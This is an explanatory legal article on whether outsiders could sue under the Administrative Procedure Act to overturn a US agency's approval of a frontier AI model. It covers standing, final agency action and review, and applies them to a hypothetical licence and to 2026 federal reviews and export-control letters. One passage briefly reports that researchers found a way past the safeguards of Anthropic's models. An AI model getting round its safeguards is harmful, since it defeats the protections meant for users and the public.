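# Who could sue to overturn a US agency's approval of a frontier AI model, and how a court would review it

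## How an outsider challenges a federal approval in court

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, market a pesticide or put satellites into orbit must first get permission from a federal agency. Depending on the statute, this permission may be called a licence, a clearance or a permit. Each is an approval, meaning an agency's decision that a particular product or project may go ahead. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. Under the APA, an outside challenger, meaning a person, group, company or state other than the applicant, can sometimes persuade a federal court to overturn an approval.

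As of December 2026 no federal statute requires approval for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), so no court has heard a challenge of this kind. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would introduce such a requirement. If Congress enacts it or something like it, the APA would still matter. Where a statute creates no right to sue of its own, the APA supplies a general one, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). A court would then work through roughly these questions:

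1. Has the agency taken final action, with legal consequences?
2. Does the plaintiff have standing, the personal stake that the Constitution requires?
3. Does the APA let this plaintiff sue?
4. Has Congress barred review of this decision?
5. Was the decision lawful?
6. If it was unlawful, what should the court do about it?

A challenger who fails on any of questions 1 to 4 loses without a ruling on whether the agency was right.

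### Approvals and refusals

Congress tends to give developers a route to court when an agency refuses their applications. Under the drug statute, section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, "the applicant" has sixty days to appeal an order refusing or withdrawing approval, but the section provides no matching appeal from an order granting it. The tobacco law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces as *Section 912 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, allows "any person adversely affected" by a denial, not only the applicant, to petition a court within thirty days. Like the drug statute, this provision does not cover challenges to approvals.

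If an agency wrongly approves a model, usually only an outsider will sue, because the developer has what it asked for and the agency will not sue itself. Whether outsiders can sue therefore matters more for approvals than for refusals. The outsider has to make the awkward complaint that the government was too lenient with someone else. In 1983 Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, argued that standing should "frequently be unavailable" for complaints that an agency unlawfully failed to restrict another party, and that such suits interfered seriously with executive power, as Cass Sunstein recounts in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). In the 1960s, by contrast, judges often let people sue when a regulatory programme existed for their benefit, according to *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency.

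### Model M and six possible challengers

In a hypothetical case, Congress has passed a licensing statute that bars anyone from releasing a frontier model without the Commerce Department's approval. A developer applies for a licence to release Model M. The department conducts a confidential review, relies largely on the developer's own tests, and grants the licence.

Relying on the applicant's tests would not by itself be unusual. Drug approvals also rest heavily on studies the applicant submits, and section 355 requires the government to refuse to approve a drug if those studies do not include adequate safety tests.

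Six parties want the licence overturned: a resident of an ordinary town who fears that Model M could cause a catastrophe, an AI safety association with members around the country, a company whose servers were broken into by one of the developer's earlier models, a rival developer, a neighbour of the data centre where Model M will run, and a state.

### Final agency action

Section 704 of the APA, in the U.S. Code's chapter *Judicial Review* (2018), lets courts review "final agency action" for which no other court remedy is adequate. Both "final" and "agency action" have technical meanings. The National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "agency action" to include a licence, and a licence to include an "approval". The approval granted to Model M's developer is therefore agency action, as a refusal would have been.

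An agency's action is final when it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A tentative or intermediate step does not qualify. Model M's licence is final because the department has finished deciding and the developer may now lawfully do something the statute had prohibited. By contrast, some courts have declined to review press releases and negotiating positions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Non-binding guidance can also escape review.

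Under this requirement, a challenger must attack a specific decision that causes harm, such as the licence for Model M. If the safety association thinks Commerce's whole approach to testing AI is inadequate, it cannot ask a judge to reform the programme. It can, however, raise the department's earlier mistakes in its suit over the licence, because section 704 makes preliminary rulings reviewable along with the final decision. It does not have to ask the department to reconsider first, unless a statute or the department's own rules require that.

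### Standing

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which judges read to require a plaintiff with a personal stake in the outcome. The Supreme Court set out the modern three-part test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must first show injury in fact, which is harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The second requirement is traceability, a causal link between the challenged decision and the harm that doesn't rest on guesses about what other people will do. The third is redressability, which means that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy or prevent the harm.

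Each part of the standing test is difficult for a different challenger. The catastrophe the resident fears would be a very grave injury, but it has not happened and may never happen. The company whose servers the earlier model entered has suffered an actual loss, but the licence it wants to overturn covers a different model. The neighbour may find it easy to show a local nuisance but harder to show that the data centre would go quiet without Model M.

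A harm can count as an injury in fact even if many people share it. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court considered a suit under the APA to stop officials approving a ski resort in the Mineral King Valley, in California's Sequoia National Forest. The Court accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife that many people enjoy could be such an injury. The club still lost, because a plaintiff needs more than strong concern about a subject, however expert and sincere. It had relied on its "special interest" in conservation and had not alleged that the resort would affect its own members' use of the valley.

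An association can therefore seek standing in two ways. Associational standing lets it sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. Environmental groups established this in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), in which members described the swimming, fishing and picnicking they had given up because of a polluted river, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Organisational standing covers injury to the association's own activities. The AI safety association could try either, with evidence that a member was injured or that its own operations were damaged.

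A state can also sue as an outsider. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had standing to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court still required a concrete injury, but gave weight to the state's special interest in protecting its citizens and natural environment.

"Third-party standing" means suing to assert somebody else's legal rights, which courts generally forbid. The rule does not bar a challenger merely for being outside the dealings between agency and developer, though everyday speech would call her a third party. The data centre's neighbour would run into the rule if she argued that Model M's training had infringed a novelist's copyright, because those rights belong to the novelist. The rule does not apply if she argues that the department broke the licensing statute and that she suffers for it, because the injury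 is her own.

### Section 702, phrase by phrase

The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have standing. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a right to sue that the law gives to people in their position. Section 702 of the APA provides one. It entitles a person to judicial review if they are "suffering legal wrong because of agency action" or are "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action "within the meaning of a relevant statute".

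The APA defines "person" to include individuals, companies, associations, and public or private organisations other than federal agencies, so all six challengers should qualify.

"Legal wrong" is narrower. When Congress wrote the APA, the phrase meant harm to an interest that a statute or the common law protected. An agency that revokes a firm's licence, for example, may well do the firm a legal wrong. An approval neither takes anything from outsiders nor requires anything of them, so most outside challengers rely on the rest of the sentence.

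Some lawyers in 1946 read "adversely affected or aggrieved" as a reference to other statutes in which Congress had expressly let such people sue. On their reading, Congress could authorise citizens to enforce a regulatory programme even if they had suffered no specific injury. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court instead required a plaintiff to have suffered injury in fact and to have an interest at least arguably within the "zone of interests" that the statute in question protects or regulates.

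The "relevant statute" is the one under which the agency acted, not the APA itself, so for Model M it would be the licensing statute. The Supreme Court describes the test as undemanding. In *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), it repeated that a plaintiff fails only if her interests are "so marginally related to or inconsistent with" the statute's purposes that Congress cannot reasonably have meant to permit the suit.

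That case shows that the result can depend on where a court looks for those purposes. The FDA had refused to authorise a line of e-cigarettes. The manufacturer sued together with retailers who wanted to sell them, and the FDA argued that only the manufacturer, as the applicant, could sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for seven justices, held that the retailers could sue too. They lost sales because of the refusal and risked criminal penalties if they sold the product anyway. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent focused on the provision that the FDA had allegedly violated, which set out a process between the manufacturer and the agency and gave retailers no rights or role in it.

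A licensing statute for AI would probably set up a similar process between the developer and the department. On Jackson's approach, that would count against all six challengers unless the statute gave outsiders some part in the process or otherwise showed that Congress meant to protect them. On Barrett's approach, a court would consider the whole statute, including any aim of protecting the public. Even so, the rival's lost sales and the neighbour's disturbed peace are not the most obvious concerns of a law about dangerous AI. The rival could cite a 1940 case in which the Supreme Court held that a radio licensee's competitors were "adversely affected" by the order granting the licence, though that was under the communications statute and not the APA.

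In *R. J. Reynolds*, the FDA pointed out that tobacco applications are confidential, so retailers might lack the information to win a challenge. Barrett accepted that this might be true, but said the statute gave the right to sue to people affected by the decision, even if others were better placed to contest it. The secrecy of Model M's review may likewise make an outsider's case harder to win without taking away the right to bring it.

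Outsiders may have longer to sue than one would expect. If the licensing statute set no deadline, a general six-year limit would apply. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the agency's action injures the plaintiff, not when the agency acts. *Corner Post* concerned a regulation, but its reasoning seems to apply to a licence as well. A firm that Model M harmed five years after the model's release might therefore still have time to challenge the original approval. However, Congress often sets shorter limits, and a suit can become moot if the developer withdraws the model before the court rules.

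### When Congress has closed the courthouse

Section 701(a) exempts some decisions from review under the APA. The first exception applies when another statute precludes review. Courts strongly presume that Congress wants review, but a statute can overcome that presumption without expressly banning it. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), milk consumers challenged federal milk market orders. The statute let milk handlers contest those orders after first objecting to the agency, but it gave consumers no such procedure. The Supreme Court held that consumers could not get around this limit by suing under the APA.

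If the licensing statute gave only applicants a right to sue, the developer of Model M would cite *Block* to argue that outsiders could not. The outsider's best reply would be that a statute that lets applicants appeal refusals leaves approvals to be reviewed under the APA. Which of them was right would depend on the statute's details.

The other exception covers action "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts apply it rarely, mainly when a statute is so open-ended that it gives them no standard to judge by. An agency's decision not to take enforcement action against someone usually falls under this exception. So did a CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee under a power to act in the "interests of the United States". Whether a court could review a model's approval might therefore depend on the wording of the statute. If Congress let Commerce approve a model only after finding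 that it posed no unreasonable risk, a court would have a standard to apply. If Commerce could approve any model "in the national interest", the government would have a credible argument that no court could review the approval.

### What the court examines, and what it can order

A challenger who gets this far can argue that the approval was unlawful. Section 706(2)(A) requires a court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion ...". Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, the judge decides whether the department considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation that fits the evidence, not whether Model M is safe. The approval would be vulnerable if the department had ignored an important risk, but much less so if it had weighed the risk and reached a debatable conclusion. Judges decide for themselves what the licensing statute means,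 and since 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

Under the record rule, the court judges the decision on the administrative record, which is the material the department had before it when it decided, and on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Commerce therefore could not defend the licence with a justification its lawyers thought of later, and a challenger could not ordinarily win by producing a better safety test after the decision. With a record made up mostly of the developer's tests, what was included could decide the case.

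The usual remedy for an unlawful decision is vacatur, an order that strips the decision of legal effect. The APA does not provide for money damages. Unlike an injunction, vacatur does not order anyone to do something or to stop. *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of a Clean Water Act permit, which may directly concern only its holder but which a court can nullify just as it can a rule that binds millions. Sometimes a court instead sends a flawed decision back to the agency and leaves it in force while the agency tries again. Section 705 also allows a court to postpone an action's effective date during the lawsuit, where necessary to prevent irreparable injury. If a model is about to be released, that interim order might matter more to the challenger than winning the case two years later.

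The Justice Department has argued since 2018 that the words "set aside" do not authorise vacatur, and that courts should grant relief only to the parties before them. The argument gained some support from *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. But the Court expressly left vacatur undecided, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* that lower courts have continued to set rules aside for everyone.

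Outside challengers have a good argument for vacatur whichever side prevails in the wider dispute. A regulated company can get everything it needs from an order that exempts it alone, but such an order does nothing for an outsider, to whom the decision never applied. Brian Chen, a federal appeals court clerk, argues in *APA Vacatur and the Complete-Relief Principle*, on a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, that courts may therefore vacate agency decisions for unregulated plaintiffs even if they should not for regulated ones. This is especially clear for a single licence, because a court cannot cancel Model M's approval for one resident and leave it in force for everybody else.

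## The 2026 federal reviews of frontier models: is there a decision to challenge?

Model M's licence is hypothetical, but federal officials reviewed real frontier models in 2026 and affected when the public could use them. They had no licensing statute to apply, so they relied on an executive order, an export-control law and the companies' cooperation. An outsider who wanted to undo a result would first have to work out whether anyone had made a decision that a court could review.

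### From the June order to the December deadlines

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies sixty days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to designate some models "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

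Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI developer Anthropic that, until further notice, it would need a licence to export its Mythos or Fable models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

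Commerce first relaxed the restriction on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News (2026) reported.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the public launch came on 9 July and that Google had also given the government early access to a model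 by 21 July.

The framework followed in August. A White House official said it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration decided to show it only to participating companies. People who attended briefings said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

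On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate safety accord, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with the six companies. Each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, then put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company's hiring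 of an auditor, or its failure to hire one, is not an agency decision that an outsider could challenge in court.

### Suing over the executive order

The AI safety association cannot use the APA to challenge the June order itself, even though the reviews grew out of it, because the President is not an "agency" under the Act. The Supreme Court held this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a case that arose after Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the census counted federal employees stationed overseas. Congress had not expressly included the President in the APA, and the Court, out of respect for the separation of powers, would not infer that he was covered. Courts can still hear claims that the President has violated the Constitution.

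*Franklin* could also be an obstacle to a suit over an individual model. In that case, the Commerce Secretary compiled the census figures and reported them to the President. The report was not final, because the President could have told the Secretary to revise the figures and only the President's own statement to Congress had legal effect. Suppose that Commerce and the National Security Agency tested GPT-5.6 and made a recommendation, and that Trump then gave the go-ahead himself. The recommendation would not be final, and the go-ahead would not be agency action. The public reports attribute the go-ahead to "the Trump administration", which leaves unclear who gave it.

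Challengers would also face a standing problem after the Supreme Court's August 2026 ruling in *Trump v. California*. States had challenged an executive order on elections that told officials to compile lists of citizens, set priorities for prosecutors and propose a postal rule. The Court suspended an injunction against the order because the states probably lacked standing. It called the order "an internal directive from the President to his subordinates", which required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch. Any injury would come from what the agencies did later. The ruling was interim, but its reasoning fits Executive Order 14409 closely, because that order tells officials to design a voluntary programme and does not itself affect a resident who fears Model M.

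Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, dissented. The states did not have to use the citizenship lists, but the government had conceded that ignoring them might count as evidence in a prosecution. She thought this made the threat real enough for a lawsuit, and quoted an older case on how people respond to officials' "thinly veiled threats". The majority relied on the order's text and found no threat there. A court would face much the same choice if someone argued that the AI framework is not really voluntary.

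An outsider also could not sue to enforce the order's promise of no licensing. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Does "we do not object" have legal consequences?

The July clearance of GPT-5.6 looks more like something a court could review, if an agency gave it. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's decision is final if it is complete and has legal consequences.

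The clearance probably meets the first requirement, because OpenAI launched the model a day later and nobody has described the decision as provisional. It is harder to show that the clearance had legal consequences. No statute required OpenAI to get permission, so it could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Because officials had no power to forbid the release, their clearance on 8 July gave OpenAI no new right and was legally only an opinion.

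In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged advice from the Fish and Wildlife Service about a federal irrigation project and two endangered species of fish. The Service was formally only advising the agency that ran the project, but if that agency met the conditions in the advice, it could harm some of the fish without breaking the Endangered Species Act. The Court held that the advice was final because it changed the agency's legal position. If Commerce had promised not to impose export controls on GPT-5.6 so long as OpenAI released it on agreed terms, the clearance would have started to resemble that advice. No public document shows such a promise, though the secret framework might contain one.

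Many observers think the voluntary label is misleading. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, taking part may prove mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

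The timing supports Conner. OpenAI restricted its launch exactly two weeks after Commerce had in effect taken a competitor's best models off the market, and the company probably had that in mind.

It is less certain whether practical pressure is enough in court. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an officially non-binding guidance document because the Environmental Protection Agency treated it as binding. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), the same court refused to review recommended methods for surveying land for a rare butterfly. Builders complained that they had little choice but to follow the methods, but the law did not require them to, and the court held that practical effects count only if they change someone's legal obligations. A challenger would want evidence that the AI framework is more like the guidance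 in *Appalachian Power*, such as a message warning a developer that it would get its own export-control letter if it launched without clearance. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators sought similar information, asking what authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls, and how they document those requests consistently with the APA.

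Even good evidence that the administration coerced the developer might not help someone who wants the approval overturned. A resident who thinks GPT-5.6 is too dangerous to release objects that the pressure ended too soon. If a judge agreed that the administration was running a licensing system without authority from Congress, the natural remedy would be to end the licensing, not to make it stricter. Setting aside the clearance would not take GPT-5.6 off the market either, because no law requires a developer to get one before releasing a model. The resident would therefore struggle to show redressability, even if the clearance somehow counted as final.

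### Asking a court to make the government step in

The resident could instead argue that, because Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic's models in June, it acted unlawfully by not using them against GPT-5.6. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is an obstacle to that argument. In that case, death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a purpose for which it had never approved them, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to take enforcement action, because it involves judgements about resources and priorities that agencies are better placed to make. An agency that declines to act also generally doesn't exercise coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which courts often protect.

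A challenger can overcome the presumption if Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The Court also left open a possible exception for an agency that adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Neither exception looks promising for a challenge over GPT-5.6. The provision that Lutnick cited in June requires Commerce to establish "appropriate" controls on certain technologies, which gives a judge little basis for reviewing a refusal to act. Nor has the administration abandoned its duties, since it has just suspended one company's models and asked another to delay its launch.

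Whether a court can review an approval can depend on the approval's form. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote to the backers of a new options-trading system, saying they would not recommend enforcement action against it. Futures exchanges that stood to lose business sued. In *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC* (1989), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that *Chaney* barred it from reviewing the staff's letter, but that it could review the commission's formal order registering the firm that would clear the system's trades. The GPT-5.6 clearance resembles the letter, whereas Model M's licence would resemble the registration order.

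### The export-control exemption

Commerce's letters to Anthropic are much easier to describe as final agency action. They imposed a legal duty to apply for a licence on 12 June and removed it on 30 June. The 26 June letter was the closest the government came to issuing an approval all year, because it let chosen partners use a model that Commerce still restricted for others.

However, Lutnick sent the first letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under that law from most of the APA. Those functions "shall not be subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of title 5. Section 551 contains the APA's definitions, and sections 553 to 559 contain its procedures for making rules and deciding cases. Sections 701 to 706 are the judicial review provisions, which an outsider's whole case would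 depend on. So nobody could use the APA to challenge Lutnick's lifting of the controls on the ground that he ignored evidence of danger or failed to explain his decision.

The exemption would not apply to Model M's licence if Congress created that licence in a separate statute. If Congress instead added it to the export-control law, perhaps because Commerce already has a licensing office under that law, all six challengers would lose their APA claims unless the new provision restored them.

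Constitutional claims would probably survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee's dismissal fell outside APA review, but he could still argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights, because the Supreme Court treats such claims as barred only if Congress has clearly said so. Anthropic has had mixed results with constitutional arguments in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, under different statutes. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court in Washington then held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

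These arguments work better for developers than for outsiders. The resident has no obvious constitutional right to have the government restrict a private company's product. A rival developer would have a somewhat better claim if officials had cleared GPT-5.6 but held back the rival's equivalent model for no rational reason. Even then, its real complaint would be about its own treatment, not OpenAI's clearance.

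The other claim that might survive is that an official exceeded the powers Congress gave them. *Dart v. United States* (1988) arose under an earlier export law, which declared certain Commerce Department orders final and not subject to judicial review. The appeals court in Washington nevertheless ruled for an exporter, because the law allowed the official only to affirm, modify or vacate an administrative judge's decision, and he had reversed it.

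Legion LegalTech, a US company and Anthropic customer, brought a claim of this kind over the June directive. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Losing a service it had paid for would be a straightforward injury.

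Mayer Brown sets out several points that could support the argument:

- Commerce had previously controlled some models' weights, the numbers that training produces, but never a model as such.
- In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had taken the view that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export.
- A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
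- One of the two rules behind the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick restricted access for foreigners everywhere.

Legion might also point to section 4817, the other authority behind the letter. It provides for controls on technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic restrictions had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

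These are respectable arguments, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court made beyond-authority claims very hard to win. The agency must have acted entirely outside its delegated powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. A debatable reading of the word "export" may not be enough. Commerce also withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, which probably made the case moot unless the judge thought the department was likely to issue another like it.

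Legion's arguments would hurt the case of someone who wants a model kept off the market. If Commerce had no power to restrict Fable 5, nobody needed its permission to release the model. To revive the controls, the resident would have to show that Commerce could not lawfully withdraw its own licence requirement, and nothing in the public accounts of the letters suggests this.

### The suit over the secret framework

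The exemption does not list section 552 of the APA, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives people a right to request agency records. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarianism, has used FOIA to try to find out how the reviews work. On 7 August it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It sued all four on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy prevents judicial review altogether, because courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

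The group wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and trusted partners, and the legal basis for the programme. It also wants the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same executive order. It says it is not seeking classified material, such as the benchmarks that determine which models count as covered.

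Protect Democracy does not have to show that AI has harmed it or ever will. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court said that people suing under FOIA need only show that they "sought and were denied specific agency records". Congress gave requesters a right to the records, so the refusal is itself the injury. The AI safety association could make its own request and sue on the same basis, without finding a member whom Model M had hurt. But a plaintiff needs standing for each claim, so a refused request would let the association sue for documents but would not give it standing to challenge a model's release.

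The lawsuit has so far produced a list of records, but not the records themselves. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over what they could by the end of that month. It later narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government claimed exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information, confidential business information and internal or presidential deliberations. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether those exemptions apply.

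The accompanying index briefly describes each record, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for classified information. But in August a White House official had defended keeping it private by saying that officials do not broadcast everything "just because things are unclassified", which suggests the document was not classified. The only record the government pointed to for the programme's legal authority was a May draft of an executive order on AI security.

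The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the partners that could have a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, to 17 September. If the court orders the government to release even the senders' names, outsiders may learn whether an agency or the White House was making these decisions.

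## Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife: the three-part test and people a decision does not regulate

Knowing who cleared a model would show only whether there is a decision to review. An outsider would still need standing to challenge that decision. The leading case on standing is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, which concerned American aid to overseas projects that allegedly threatened crocodiles and elephants.

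The Endangered Species Act requires each federal agency to consult the Interior Department (or Commerce, for marine species) to ensure that projects it funds or authorises are unlikely to jeopardise an endangered species. A 1978 rule extended this duty to projects abroad, but in 1986 the government limited it to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued to make the Interior Secretary restore the 1978 rule. They argued that without consultation, American-funded projects would speed up extinctions in other countries.

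The groups relied on sworn statements from two members to show that the change would hurt someone in particular. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in 1986 and intended to return, hoping to see the crocodile itself. She said that American work on Egypt's Aswan High Dam would harm her. Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka in 1981, to a place where a US agency was now funding a development project, and hoped to return and see elephants and leopards. When a lawyer asked her when she would go, she said that there was a civil war and that she didn't know, but it would not be next year.

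Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that the law protects a person's wish to see an animal, and he assumed the projects threatened the species. The statements still failed, because neither showed that the damage would soon affect Kelly or Skilbred. Their earlier visits did not prove they would go again, and "some day" intentions, with no plans or dates, did not make an injury imminent. In a footnote Scalia conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept", but he would not extend it to an injury at some indefinite time that depended partly on the plaintiff's own choices.

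The groups also argued that anyone with a professional interest in a threatened species should be able to sue. Scalia objected that an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a project in Sri Lanka. By the same reasoning, a researcher's professional interest in dangerous AI models would not be enough to let her challenge Model M's licence.

### When the government regulates someone else

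Every plaintiff has to show injury in fact, traceability and redressability, and *Lujan* also settled how much proof this requires at each stage of the suit. General allegations may be enough at the start. If the government later asks for judgment without a trial, the plaintiff needs sworn statements of specific facts, and at trial she has to prove any of those facts that the government disputes.

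How much a plaintiff must show to establish standing depends on whether the government is regulating her or someone else. A developer refused a licence will have little trouble, because the refusal injures it and a court can undo the refusal. When a plaintiff complains that the government has regulated someone else unlawfully, or too little, her injury usually depends on how that party responds, and perhaps on how others do. She must produce facts showing that they have acted, or will act, in a way that injures her and that a court ruling would change. Scalia wrote that standing is still possible in such cases but ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish.

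The early part of this chain is easy to show for Model M. The developer applied for a licence because it wants to release the model, so it presumably will. After that, somebody has to misuse the model, or the model has to cause unintended damage, and the harm has to reach the plaintiff.

Four justices thought Defenders of Wildlife also had a redressability problem. The groups had sued the Interior Secretary, but other agencies were funding the projects and might not have treated his rule as binding. The American agency had also supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, and the project might have gone ahead without that money. Model M's challengers would have less trouble with the first point, because Commerce grants the licence and the developer cannot lawfully release the model without one. The second point is more worrying for them, because if rivals already sell models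 that are just as dangerous, the government can argue that removing Model M would leave the plaintiff no safer.

### The neighbour of the dam

Some statutes require an agency to follow a procedure before it decides, such as holding a hearing or studying environmental effects. If the agency skips the procedure, an outsider who complains will find it difficult to show that the omission mattered, because the agency might have made the same decision anyway.

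Scalia dealt with this in a footnote, using the example of someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam that needs a federal licence. She can sue over a missing environmental impact statement even though she cannot show that the statement would have changed the agency's decision, and even if the dam will take many years to build. The footnote therefore relaxes the redressability and immediacy requirements for people whom a procedure is meant to protect.

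A plaintiff asserting a procedural right must still have a concrete interest of her own at stake. In the Court's example, someone living beside the site of a proposed dam has one, because the dam threatens her home. Someone at the other end of the country cannot sue, even if she is right that the agency broke the law, because the dam threatens nothing of hers.

Suppose the licensing statute required Commerce to invite public comments before approving a model, and it didn't. The footnote would help an outsider who could show that Model M threatened an interest of hers, but it is hard to say who is exposed to a model in the way a neighbour is exposed to a dam. A procedure meant to prevent cyberattacks would not protect the data centre's neighbour from noise. The resident might answer that software can put everyone at risk, wherever they live. The number of people at risk would not defeat her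 standing, but she would still have to show that the risk to her was real, which the government would dispute.

### Why the citizen-suit clause did not help

The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue to stop a violation. The appeals court had held that this gave everyone a right to proper consultation, and that losing the right was itself an injury. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that Article III does not allow a federal court to hear a case from a plaintiff whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law, and who wants a remedy that would benefit her no more than anyone else. Scalia reasoned that if Congress could turn the public's interest in lawful government into an individual right, it could transfer to the courts the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. An AI statute that let "any person" challenge an approval would therefore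 give the resident a cause of action but not standing.

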